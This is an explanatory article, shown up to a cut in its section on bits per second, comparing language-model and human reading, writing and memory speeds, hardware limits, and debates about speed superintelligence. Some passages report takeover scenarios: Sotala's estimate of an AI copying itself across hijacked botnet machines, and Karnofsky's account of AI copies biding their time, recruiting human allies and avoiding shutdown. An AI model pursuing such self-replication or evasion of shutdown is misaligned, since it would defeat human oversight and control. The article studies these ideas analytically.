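# Machine speed and memory advantages over humans

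## What is being compared

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, read and write text many times faster than people. The computers that run them also keep exact copies of documents, while human memories fade and become distorted. Both differences come up in arguments about whether AI systems will outcompete people at mental work and whether people will be able to supervise them.

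Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* of February 2025 gave lawyers and four commercial AI tools the same questions about the same documents. One item was to summarise, in one paragraph, the new filing requirements in a US rule against money laundering that ran to more than 100 pages. On the kinds of task that all four tools attempted, the lawyers reported spending an average of 38 minutes and 36 seconds per question. The slowest tool averaged about six minutes and the fastest 28.6 seconds, including file upload. The tools' summaries also covered more of the points on a checklist, 58.9% to 77.2% against 50.3% for the lawyers.

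The comparison involves five claims. Three are factual: language models write faster than people, they read faster, and machines store more information and lose less of it. The other two are that speed and memory may give AI systems an edge when they compete with people, and that they may weaken human control, since a supervisor who reads at a human pace cannot follow everything a fast system does. These consequences might not follow even if all three factual claims are true, because a system that writes quickly but gets things wrong will rarely outcompete people, and a supervisor can stay in control without reading every word.

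### How a language model reads and writes

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and common words tend to be single tokens. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (Cook, 2025), "trumpet" is one token and "flugelhorn" is four. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts a token at about three quarters of a word, or four characters, in ordinary English. At that ratio, about 1.33 tokens per word, multiplying tokens per second by 45 gives words per minute (wpm), so 50 tokens per second is 2,250 wpm. The ratio varies with the language and the model, because models split the same text differently.

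*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that people read roughly 6 tokens a second, or 270 words a minute. At that rate, a 100-page document with 500 words per page, or about 67,000 tokens, takes about three hours to read, so a lawyer who got through one in 40 minutes must have skimmed it.

A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that training fixes and that don't change while the model is in use. Kimi K2.6, an open model from 2026, has about a trillion weights. To answer a request, the hardware runs tokens through the weights in two stages, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes in detail. The first stage, prefill, is the counterpart of reading. All the input tokens are available from the start, so the model can process them in parallel, and it saves intermediate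 results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The second stage, decode, is the counterpart of writing. The model normally generates one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it.

A language model takes much longer to write a token than to read one. In Epoch AI's idealised figures for a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, the arithmetic for an input of 8,000 tokens takes about a millisecond. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, fetching the weights from memory alone takes about 870 milliseconds, because all 500 gigabytes must be fetched once for every token. Requests that run at the same time share these fetches, which is why providers process many together.

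Many models also generate reasoning tokens, text in which they work through a problem before answering. The user often sees none of it, though OpenAI counts and bills it as output. If a model runs at 100 tokens a second and generates 9,000 reasoning tokens before a 1,000-token answer, the user waits 100 seconds for the complete answer, an average of 10 visible tokens a second.

Comparisons of memory also need care, because a model can draw on information in three places: its weights, its context window, and sometimes an external store. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens. An external store consists of files or databases outside the model that it can search and write to. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product whose lead model saves its plan to external memory, because the system cuts off any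 context beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost. A saved file can be retrieved exactly, but exact recall from the weights is not guaranteed, so the claim that "machines do not forget" fits files better than it fits models.

### Four quantities that pass for speed

When someone calls a model fast, they may mean any of four things.

The delay before the first word is the time a request spends in a queue plus the time for prefill, when the model reads the input. It grows with the length of the input. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with answers of 128 tokens. It found that writing the answer took up most of the total wait for short inputs, but that reading the input took longer than writing from around 2,000 tokens. Averages can hide this delay. Agrawal and colleagues point to a system for very long inputs whose published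 figures were hundreds of milliseconds per input token. At that rate, a user would have waited thousands or tens of thousands of seconds for the first word.

Serial speed is the rate at which one running copy of a model produces tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Throughput is the total number of tokens per second that a set of hardware produces for all its users. The two can differ by a factor of thousands. Epoch AI estimates that its rack could deliver 400,000 output tokens a second, while the leading commercial models of May 2026 delivered about 30 to 60 to a single user. At 35 tokens a second each, the rack could in theory serve more than 11,000 users. As the hardware handles more requests at once, throughput rises by less and less, and each user's text arrives more slowly.

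The number of copies is how many instances of a model run at the same time. Every copy uses the same weights, so an extra one needs hardware but no further training. People can't be copied, so a second human expert takes as long to train as the first.

A small example shows why it matters which of these one has. Take 100 copies that each write 50 tokens a second, and set against them a single copy that writes 5,000. Throughput is the same. Leaving aside reading time and any need for coordination, three jobs of 300,000 tokens come out like this:

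| Job | 100 copies at 50 tokens/s | One copy at 5,000 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate summaries of 3,000 tokens each | All ready after 60 seconds | First ready after 0.6 seconds, last after 60 |
| One chain of reasoning in which every step needs the one before | 100 minutes, with 99 copies idle | 60 seconds |
| One project in which a tenth of the work must run in sequence | About 11 minutes | 60 seconds |

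The last row is an instance of Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job must run in sequence, *n* workers can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*). If *s* is one tenth, 100 copies can finish the job at most 9.2 times as fast as one copy, and the speedup stays below ten however many copies are added.

In the table, the single fast copy always does at least as well as the many slower copies, because it can do the jobs one after another. It is also harder to buy. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a theoretical model to show that as a provider spreads one copy over more chips, communication between the chips eventually adds more time than the extra chips save. Serial speed on given hardware therefore has a limit, whatever the provider spends, but more hardware can always run more copies. Slower copies are also enough for much work. For example,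 a hundred customers who each read 6 tokens a second have no use for 5,000 tokens a second.

How much work comes in long chains is disputed. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to distinguish "wide" problems from "deep" ones. In an easy puzzle, many blanks can be filled independently, so extra processors help, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. They argue that planning, physical simulation and mathematical question answering are deep in general. Their argument depends on a widely believed but unproved assumption in complexity theory and concerns the worst case. They grant that a parallel method may solve most instances that arise in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

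Experiments with teams of AI agents (models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task) support the same conclusion. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team over 260 configurations. On financial analysis, which splits into parts easily, the best kind of team beat the single agent by 80.8%. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim, Gu and colleagues attributed much of the loss to communication, because a single agent can see its whole history while a team must compress that history into messages. But they gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computation, so each team member had less. The losses are therefore stronger evidence against dividing a fixed amount of computation than against adding copies on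 extra hardware.

Anthropic's research product sends out several agents to search in parallel, which the company says cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. Such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also considered them a poor fit for work with many dependencies between agents, and said that most coding tasks have less work that can be done in parallel.

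The number of copies may matter more for supervision than the speed of each one. One copy writes 50 tokens a second, about eight times as fast as a person who reads 6 tokens a second can follow. Reading everything the hundred copies write, as they write it, would take more than 800 people.

### Holding quality fixed

A rate in tokens per second measures how much text a model produces, regardless of its quality. A model that needs three times as many words as a person to make the same point must write three times as fast to finish in the same time. In a later comparison on legal research, summarised by the legal news site Mondaq, lawyers took 25 minutes and the AI systems took less than five, but the AI answers were two to three times as long.

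A fair comparison therefore either sets a standard of quality and measures how long each side takes to reach it, or sets a total working time and measures how good the result is. The Vals AI study was not designed to do either, so its speed ratios mean different things for different tasks. For summaries, the tools were faster and also scored higher, so their time advantage doesn't need to be adjusted for lower quality. For redlining, which means marking up changes to a contract, the lawyers scored 79.7% and neither of the two tools tested scored above 65%. A speed ratio for redlining would compare finished work with work that still needs a lawyer.

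Even the summary scores are somewhat suspect. A language model marked the summaries against points that law firms had listed in advance, and longer answers tended to get credit for more of them. The lawyers wrote tersely, perhaps because nobody had told them what the summaries were for. Vendors could also withdraw from any task before publication, and three withdrew from at least one, which probably makes the tools as a group look better than they are. These problems could well account for part of the tools' lead in quality, but they can't explain a speed gap of half a minute versus half an hour.

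Checking takes time too. Suppose a tool drafts in one minute what a lawyer drafts in 40, and the lawyer then spends 20 minutes finding and fixing its mistakes. The drafting is 40 times faster, but the client gets the document only 1.9 times faster. This second figure, the end-to-end speed-up, is the one that matters for competition. If the lawyer sends the draft without reading it, the end-to-end speed-up rises towards 40, but any mistakes stay in the document.

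### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparing the signalling rates of nerve cells and chips can show what is physically possible, but not how much useful work a brain or a model gets out of each signal. The three factual claims therefore require measurements of both humans and models. Laboratory studies provide the human measurements, but participants often read and remember short texts that are unimportant to them. Benchmarks provide rates and recall scores for models under stated conditions, which a busy commercial service may not match.

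Timed contests between people and AI systems come closest to testing the competitive edge, because the organisers can fix the task and the time budget. But a contest needs a clear score, and much paid work has none. Observations of deployed systems, in financial markets or in cyberattacks, show speed where real money or security is at stake, but they seldom separate the effect of speed from other differences between the parties. Testing the claim about control requires studies in which people supervise a fast system, because measurements of tokens per second cannot show whether a person with limited time notices what the system has done wrong and can still stop it.

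## Arguments from hardware

Long before anyone could measure a language model's speed, writers on AI argued that a machine doing the work of a brain should do it faster, because computer components switch and signal faster than nerve cells. The best-known version of this argument is in a list of machine advantages in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list.

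### Bostrom's and Sotala's lists

A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second. A processor in 2014 ran at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Bostrom inferred that a brain can perform little more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, so it must do a great many things in parallel. Many important algorithms do not divide into parallel steps. Nerve signals also travel at 120 metres a second or less, compared with 300 million for light. If any two parts of a system must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, a brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across, but a computer could be the size of a dwarf planet.

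Other arguments concern capacity and wear. The skull limits people to somewhat under 100 billion neurons, while a computer can fill a warehouse. People hold four or five items in working memory, tire after a few hours and decline after a few decades. Programs can also be copied, and a copy starts with everything the original had learned, whereas a child starts with almost nothing. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling their databases every hour or so, so that each would have what all the others had just learned. Language models only partly fit this picture. Their weights stay fixed in use, so new information given to one copy reaches the others only through a shared external store or another round of training.

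In a piece for Edge, Bostrom wrote that better architectures and learning algorithms might matter more than processing power and memory. His book *Superintelligence* treats speed as only one of three forms of superintelligence, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines a speed superintelligence as one that does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice at any speed.

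Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes Bostrom's illustration of a superfast mind. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Language models can read a book in seconds without being such a mind, because they process many input tokens at once during prefill. Writing a thesis is harder to speed up this way, because its later chapters depend on its earlier ones.

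Two years before Bostrom's book, Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covered much of the same ground. Sotala pointed out that even a small speed advantage adds up. A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of working time over a year, enough to outcompete a mind with equal skills and resources. But Sotala also noted that computers were gaining power mainly by doing more in parallel. By Amdahl's law, that might speed up a train of thought only modestly, though it could let a machine consider more at once.

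Sotala points out that a productive adult takes two or three decades to raise and train, while a program can be copied in moments. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could spread over hijacked computers and run 12,000 copies of itself. The estimate assumes about 350,000 machines, the size of the largest criminal botnets at the time, each a hundred times as powerful as a 2012 PC. It also assumes that a mind needs 10<sup>13</sup> arithmetic operations a second, and the result depends heavily on this figure. Sotala also cites an estimate of at least 10<sup>18</sup> for imitating a human brain in detail, in which case the whole network could not run a single copy in real time.

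### The speed explosion

Faster minds might also design faster computers and then run on them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a speed explosion and quotes a version that Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, published in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that AI programs as good as human engineers take over the designing. Their first doubling takes two calendar years. On the new machines they get through two years of work in one year, on the next generation in six months, and so on:

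2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Time since AI matched human engineers | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2× |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 years | 4× |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3 years 6 months | 8× |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 1.4 days short of 4 years | 1,024× |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 2 minutes short of 4 years | About 1,000,000× |

The calculation that fits infinitely many doublings into four years leaves out the time needed to build the computers, which Sotala names as one thing that could stop the process. Later doublings would require manufacturing and installing a new generation of processors in two minutes, which nobody can do. If each generation needs an extra three months of manufacturing, however fast its designers think, the design work still adds up to four years, but twenty doublings take nine. Speed never becomes infinite and eventually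 doubles about every three months. This conclusion is much weaker than the original, but still alarming if the other assumptions hold.

In November 1996, on a mailing list for futurists, Yudkowsky argued that progress would accelerate even if machines got no smarter, because faster machines would speed up the design of their successors. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not smartness, and that nobody had shown that it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the sped-up designers experience them. Another participant noted that the historical rate came from human designers, whose own abilities did not rise with the power of their chips. Later doublings may take more thought than earlier ones. Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete", and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse its argument from hardware trends.

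Chalmers thought software was a bigger bottleneck to human-level AI than hardware. But he also thought human brains were unlikely to be near the physical limits of speed, so even a process that stopped at those limits could go far beyond people. He distinguished speed from intelligence, since a system that only gets faster has not become more intelligent. In his view, a speed explosion could happen without an intelligence explosion, or the reverse.

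The idea goes back to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, where it takes a different form. Solomonoff's machines become more numerous, and nothing in the equations requires any one of them to think faster. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

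d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

According to the first equation, the community grows by as much computing power as the money buys. According to the second, the rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.173, so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

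and because of the squared term, *c* becomes infinite after a finite time. If a year's spending buys a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price (*R* = 0.1), that takes about 11 years. With ten times the spending it takes about 4.6 years, and with a tenth of it about 21.5. Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down, but did expect at least a hundredfold growth in those 11 years.

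The second equation assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Solomonoff considered this too cautious, because the parts of one large machine would communicate far better than human colleagues do. The history of science gives some reason to doubt the assumption. In the comment thread under *Superintelligence 5*, Phil Goetz informally counted important advances on four published lists and reported that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. Goetz blamed poor organisation, and others answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. Either explanation would make progress slower than the equation predicts, unless artificial researchers organise themselves much better than people or find an unusual supply of easy problems.

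### Ten thousand times faster, or fifty tokens a second

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared switching rates more cautiously than Bostrom had. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even fast neurons fire only about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. If a machine needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, they argued, it would still be 10,000 times faster.

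Their online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, explains that the allowance represents a chain of 1,000 changes of state, each dependent on the one before. Any number of transistors may take part in each change. The allowance covers passing on a spike but not the neuron's "decision" whether to fire. They know of no agreed figure for that decision, though they would be surprised if the shortest possible chain were much longer than 1,000 changes. They offer the calculation as a bound on what physics allows with existing transistors wired for the purpose, not as a prediction of any current model's speed.

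The researcher Ege Erdil had already attacked the cruder version of the argument in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024). Erdil granted that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, ticks about a billion times a second, but pointed out that nothing useful happens in one tick. The figures are for Nvidia's A100 chip at 1.41 GHz:

| Operation | Time | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|
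| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Access to the nearest on-chip memory | About 20 nanoseconds | About 30 |
| Access to the next level of memory | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 200 to 350 |
| Any matrix multiplication at all | About 4.5 microseconds | About 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that keeps the chip well used | About 100 microseconds | About 140,000 |
| One token, from 200 such multiplications in sequence | About 20 milliseconds | About 28 million |

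Matrix multiplications make up most of a language model's arithmetic. A typical model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to wait for earlier ones, so each token requires at least about 200 multiplications in sequence. At 20 milliseconds a token, the model can write no more than 50 tokens a second in any one response. Serving many requests during those 20 milliseconds increases the total number of tokens written per second but doesn't speed up individual responses.

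Erdil proposed comparing total arithmetic instead. By a common estimate, a brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about as many as one of Nvidia's later H100 chips, while using 20 watts rather than 700. A large language model needs 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token, so a brain has enough capacity to run one at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that, on this measure, the models of early 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

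Models have since passed the ceiling of 50 tokens a second. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to 750 tokens a second, or about 1.3 milliseconds a token. The service uses chips from Cerebras that keep the weights beside the circuits that use them. Three months earlier, VentureBeat (2026) had reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured the trillion-weight model Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. This was 6.7 times the rate of the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs and still reached about 146 tokens a second.

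Erdil's argument had a weak assumption, that every multiplication must keep the chip well used, which is a condition about cost. If each step takes the minimum of 4.5 microseconds instead of 100, the same 200 steps take 0.9 milliseconds and the ceiling rises to about 1,100 tokens a second, although a single A100 could not fetch a large model's weights that quickly. The estimate has held up well as a description of ordinary service. OpenAI's "up to 14 times" implies a standard rate of about 54 tokens a second for Sol, and the median provider of Kimi K2.6 ran it at about 43.

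Erdil's main point also stands, because at 1 GHz a token that takes 1.3 milliseconds still takes 1.3 million ticks. At 750 tokens a second, a word takes about 1.8 million ticks. A person typing quickly produces perhaps one word a second, which is time for about 100 spikes in a row. The machine thus spends about 18,000 ticks for each spike, well above the 1,000 operations that Yudkowsky and Soares allow. It writes about 560 times as fast as the person, where their figure would make it 10,000 times as fast. The comparison is crude, since typists can think faster than they type, but it suggests that today's systems use up most of the ten-million-fold advantage on extra steps. Better hardware and software could recover some of it.

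### Replies to Erdil

Several people who answered Erdil accepted the arithmetic but disputed how much it proves about future machines. An engineer who works on AI chips proposed giving every weight in a model its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would then need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100 contains, and would run one to two million times as fast as a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> such circuits, nearly 6,000 times as many as in the engineer's example, would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock speed to about 300 kHz. The engineer answered that nobody would use a single chip when thousands of smaller ones with optical links would do, but conceded that nobody is likely to build such a machine at all, because slower hardware that many users share earns more for the same silicon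 and power.

Another commenter replied to Erdil that if one tick of a GPU does no useful work, neither does one spike of a neuron, so clock speed is a loose measure for both. The commenter preferred to compare power density. A desktop processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and a brain about 0.01, and engineers usually turn extra power into extra speed. The commenter therefore expected that once the brain's useful computations run on silicon, they could be made to run far faster. The commenter also doubted Erdil's own measure, an estimate of the brain's operations per second, because a machine might get the same results with much less arithmetic.

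More modest claims drew more agreement in the discussion. One commenter expected future systems to think 10 to 100 times faster than a person in a job such as founding a company, though "definitely not yet" and perhaps not for decades. Erdil agreed that something like this could well happen, but expected it to come from better software and greater throughput. Others replied that serial speed is what would make history go faster, because a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast can do a century of consecutive thinking in a year, which a hundred ordinary researchers cannot. One objection, which *Superintelligence 6* credits to the writer Kevin Kelly, is that faster thought soon has to wait for slower things such as factories and experiments.

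Running minds faster also reduces the total work that a given set of chips can do. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's post estimated that the two million H100s expected in 2024 could run the equivalent of about 46,500 people at human speed. If the same chips were run for speed instead, they might support 74 minds, each thinking 125 times as fast as a human, which would together do the work of about 9,300 people. The 74 fast minds could still be more useful for a problem that can't be divided up.

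### Speed and quality

A program can produce random tokens almost instantly, and a calculator does arithmetic faster than any language model, but nobody concludes that a calculator thinks faster. Erdil argued that the serial speed of systems tends to fall as they become more general and their work improves. GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but finished hard tasks sooner. One commenter had suggested that whenever AI can do a task, it does it far faster than people. Erdil countered that in 1997, a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best players only if it had vastly more time than they did.

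The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) found it hard to relate speed as such to any advance in a program's intelligence. He argued that it mattered more to have a large memory and an efficient, reliable way to find things in it.

Since then, faster hardware has weakened the link between speed and quality but not removed it. In August 2025, Cerebras ran a model with 120 billion weights at 3,000 tokens a second, according to insideHPC's *Cerebras Reports 3,000 Tokens Per Second Inference on OpenAI gpt-oss-120b Model* (2025). That was four times the rate Sol reached on Cerebras systems a year later. The highest speeds still require a smaller model, but customers no longer need one to get several hundred tokens a second. Cerebras (2026) states that the fast version of Sol has the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard version, so its answers should be just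 as good. On a set of professional tasks matched for quality, the fast version finished 5.6 times sooner. AI companies now sell the same weights in fast, priority, standard and batch tiers, as SemiAnalysis describes. For buyers of these tiers, speed now depends mostly on how much they pay.

Erdil's conclusion that models did not think faster than people was a judgement about the quality of models in early 2024, and it needs revising as models improve. One of the replies had already suggested the better test of timing two systems only on problems both can solve, since it makes no sense to call either one faster at a problem that only one of them can solve.

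### Winning without being smarter

Hardware arguments sound most threatening when they do not require the machine to be cleverer than its opponents. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern borrows from control theory the idea that speed, accuracy and intelligence can substitute for one another. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors, without any insight into its opponent, because it sees the other player's hand taking shape and forms the winning reply in time. A trader who is a nanosecond ahead may win most of the trades. DeepMind's AlphaStar program could beat people at the video game StarCraft partly through superhuman control of individual units, which researchers found so unsatisfying that they tried to limit the program's speed. Gwern remarks that people would have to put up with such an advantage "if games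 weren't games".

Gwern also thinks that language models are still far from their maximum speed. Smaller models, larger vocabularies and chips with the weights wired in might together cut the time for a programming task from 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This is a guess about improvements that nobody has yet combined, and Gwern doubts that anyone would need complicated programs so quickly. But with even part of that speedup, a system no cleverer than today's could try many more approaches before a human opponent had finished reading the first.

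The examples generalise only so far because each contest consists of quick moves with immediate results, and the slower side cannot pause to think. When two companies have six months to prepare a patent application, a lead of a few milliseconds gives no advantage, though being able to write a hundred extra drafts might. Gwern concedes that trading intelligence for speed can become unfavourable at the extremes, since a slightly smarter controller can make up for a good deal of lost speed. Speed can therefore substitute for intelligence, but the amount of speed needed varies between contests.

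Large numbers of AI copies might also substitute for greater intelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, no better and no faster. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the hardware that trained the first such system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

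Karnofsky sets aside whether such systems would turn against people and asks only what would happen if they did and worked together. One objection is that people could switch off the servers. He answers that the systems could bide their time, recruit human allies and obtain property where nobody could easily shut them down. Another objection is that rival companies' systems would keep one another in check. He answers that this fails if the systems have more in common with each other than with people. Both answers are predictions about strategy and loyalty rather than hardware, and the second assumes cooperation on a scale that no human army has achieved.

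The number of copies is easier to examine. By Epoch AI's idealised figures for Kimi K2.6, 100,000 chips could write about 16 million streams of text at once, at 35 tokens a second each. Kimi K2.6 is not the all-round remote worker Karnofsky has in mind, but the calculation shows that populations in the millions don't require exotic hardware. The number of workers falls if each has to generate many reasoning tokens for every useful sentence. The calculation also doesn't measure how much millions of identical workers could achieve together, which depends on how well their work divides up.

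### From advantages to outcomes

The legal scholar John Danaher reviewed Sotala's survey for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and asked whether the advantages support what he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis. He thinks they make a reasonably powerful case for it, but not a sufficient one. Some of the operations that make up intelligence may not run in parallel. Copies of a program may not cooperate perfectly, since a capacity for self-interest could be useful to any very intelligent machine. The advantages must also be of the right kind, because a system that reads and copies itself quickly may still be too poor at designing better AI to set off an intelligence explosion. The argument that AI will bring disaster also needs a separate premise, that the system's goals conflict with human ones, and facts about speed or memory cannot establish it.

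Several of the remaining premises can be measured. The 560-fold lead in writing depends on a rough guess at how fast people type and leaves out how fast they read and understand. Bostrom's comparison of storage depends on how much people retain and whether a model can exactly reproduce what its weights have absorbed. Gwern's exchange rate between speed and skill could be measured in contests that vary the time budget and keep the task the same.

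## Human reading, writing and memory in the laboratory

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists gave about 300 words a minute (wpm) as the normal speed of silent reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 wpm for adults reading English non-fiction. The average for fiction was 260 wpm, because its words are shorter. In 77 studies of reading aloud, the average was 183 wpm. Most adults read non-fiction silently at 175 to 300 wpm and fiction at 200 to 320 wpm. Model speed is measured in tokens, and 238 wpm is 5.3 tokens a second, slightly below the 6 that Agrawal and colleagues give as a rule of thumb.

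The average depends on which studies it includes. Brysbaert kept those in which healthy native speakers aged 17 to 60 read ordinary text silently, for comprehension or for fun, with the whole text in view. This excluded proofreading and studying for facts, which are both probably slower. Nearly all the participants lived in rich Western countries, and most were university students. In one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students read at 248 wpm and the others at 218, so the average of 238 may be a little high for adults in general.

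The older figure came from easy texts and unusual readers. In 1901 Edmund Huey timed twenty students reading an interesting novel and got 321 and 355 wpm in two sessions. Miles Tinker, who published more than 20 papers on reading speed, got about 309 wpm with paragraphs written for primary-school children. A much-copied table from 1978 listed ten readers who averaged 308 wpm. Brysbaert traced these readers to what appears to be a group of undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and noted that larger samples from the same period, in papers with the same co-author, averaged 190 to 265 wpm. Brysbaert also suspected that people read faster in one-minute tests than they could sustain, but the averages from short tests were more scattered than those from long tests, not higher.

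### Why people cannot read much faster

The eyes move along a line in jumps and take in text only when they stop. A reader sees about seven letters clearly at each stop and makes about four stops a second, or 1,680 letters a minute. At six characters per word, counting the space, that comes to 280 words per minute.

Understanding language may impose a similar limit. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read some texts and listen to matched ones at different speeds. They understood speech at 270 wpm as well as slower speech, but their comprehension fell steeply at 315 wpm. When they chose their own reading pace, they read at 269 wpm. Since listening requires no eye movements, this match suggests that people read about as fast as they can follow language in any form.

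*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the research and concluded that readers are unlikely to go from 250 wpm to 500 or 750 and still understand the text as well, despite what speed-reading courses promise. Skimming is faster and gives moderate comprehension, which is enough for some purposes. The review recommends practising reading and building language skills such as vocabulary to read faster without losing comprehension.

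Some speed-reading programs flash one word at a time in the same place, so the eyes don't have to move. Under laboratory conditions, with the best print size, the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension is no more than about 800 wpm, according to SCOPE's *Does reading speed matter?*. No one keeps up that pace through a working day, but the result shows that the brain can read faster than the 280 wpm that eye movements allow.

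Careful reading is slower than average. The reading researcher Ronald Carver estimated 200 wpm for people learning a text for a multiple-choice test and 138 wpm for people memorising it. Brysbaert found no evidence for Carver's theory that readers shift between five fixed "gears", apart from the difference between reading and scanning. But someone checking a contract for errors probably reads at closer to 200 wpm than 300.

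### Speaking, typing and composing

Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 wpm. Typing is much slower for most people. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, tested 168,960 volunteers from users of a typing website. Each volunteer read and memorised 15 sentences one at a time, typing each one as quickly and accurately as possible. They averaged 52 wpm, with a word defined as any five characters. The fastest tenth typed at more than 78 wpm and a few reached 120, while the slowest tenth stayed below 26.

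These people had chosen to take a typing test, and 72% had taken a typing course, so the general public may well type more slowly. Timing ran only from the first keypress to the last, which excluded the time spent reading the sentence. Palin, Feit and colleagues measured 36 wpm among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones (*How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*).

*Patterns of Entry and Correction in Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition Systems* (Karat, Halverson and colleagues, 1999) found that ordinary computer users typed about 33 wpm when copying but only 19 when composing. The study is small and old, and its users copied more slowly than the volunteers on the typing website. Still, composing is closer than copying to what a model does when it answers a question, because the typist has to decide what to write.

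People may think faster than they can speak or type, and some AI forecasts have used 380 wpm as the rate of "inner speech", the words people hear in their heads. The evidence for any such rate is weak because nobody can record inner speech, so researchers depend on what people report afterwards. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Rodney Korba (1990) asked students to solve verbal problems silently and then report the words they had used. The students reported clipped fragments, then expanded them into full sentences. Counting the full sentences gave an equivalent rate of more than 4,000 wpm, over ten times the figure in the forecasts. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether one counts the fragments or the sentences they stand for.

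Even a reliable measurement of the rate of inner speech would not give the speed of thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the evidence on language and thinking. Adults who report little inner speech do worse than others at judging rhymes and holding words in mind, but equally well on other tasks. People who have lost most of their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic and algebra.

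### Bits per second

Speeds for different tasks and languages can be compared in bits, the unit of information in information theory. Words per minute cannot be used to compare typing with memorising a deck of cards, or even English with Vietnamese. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one syllable out of 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, and a syllable that the listener could have guessed carries fewer.

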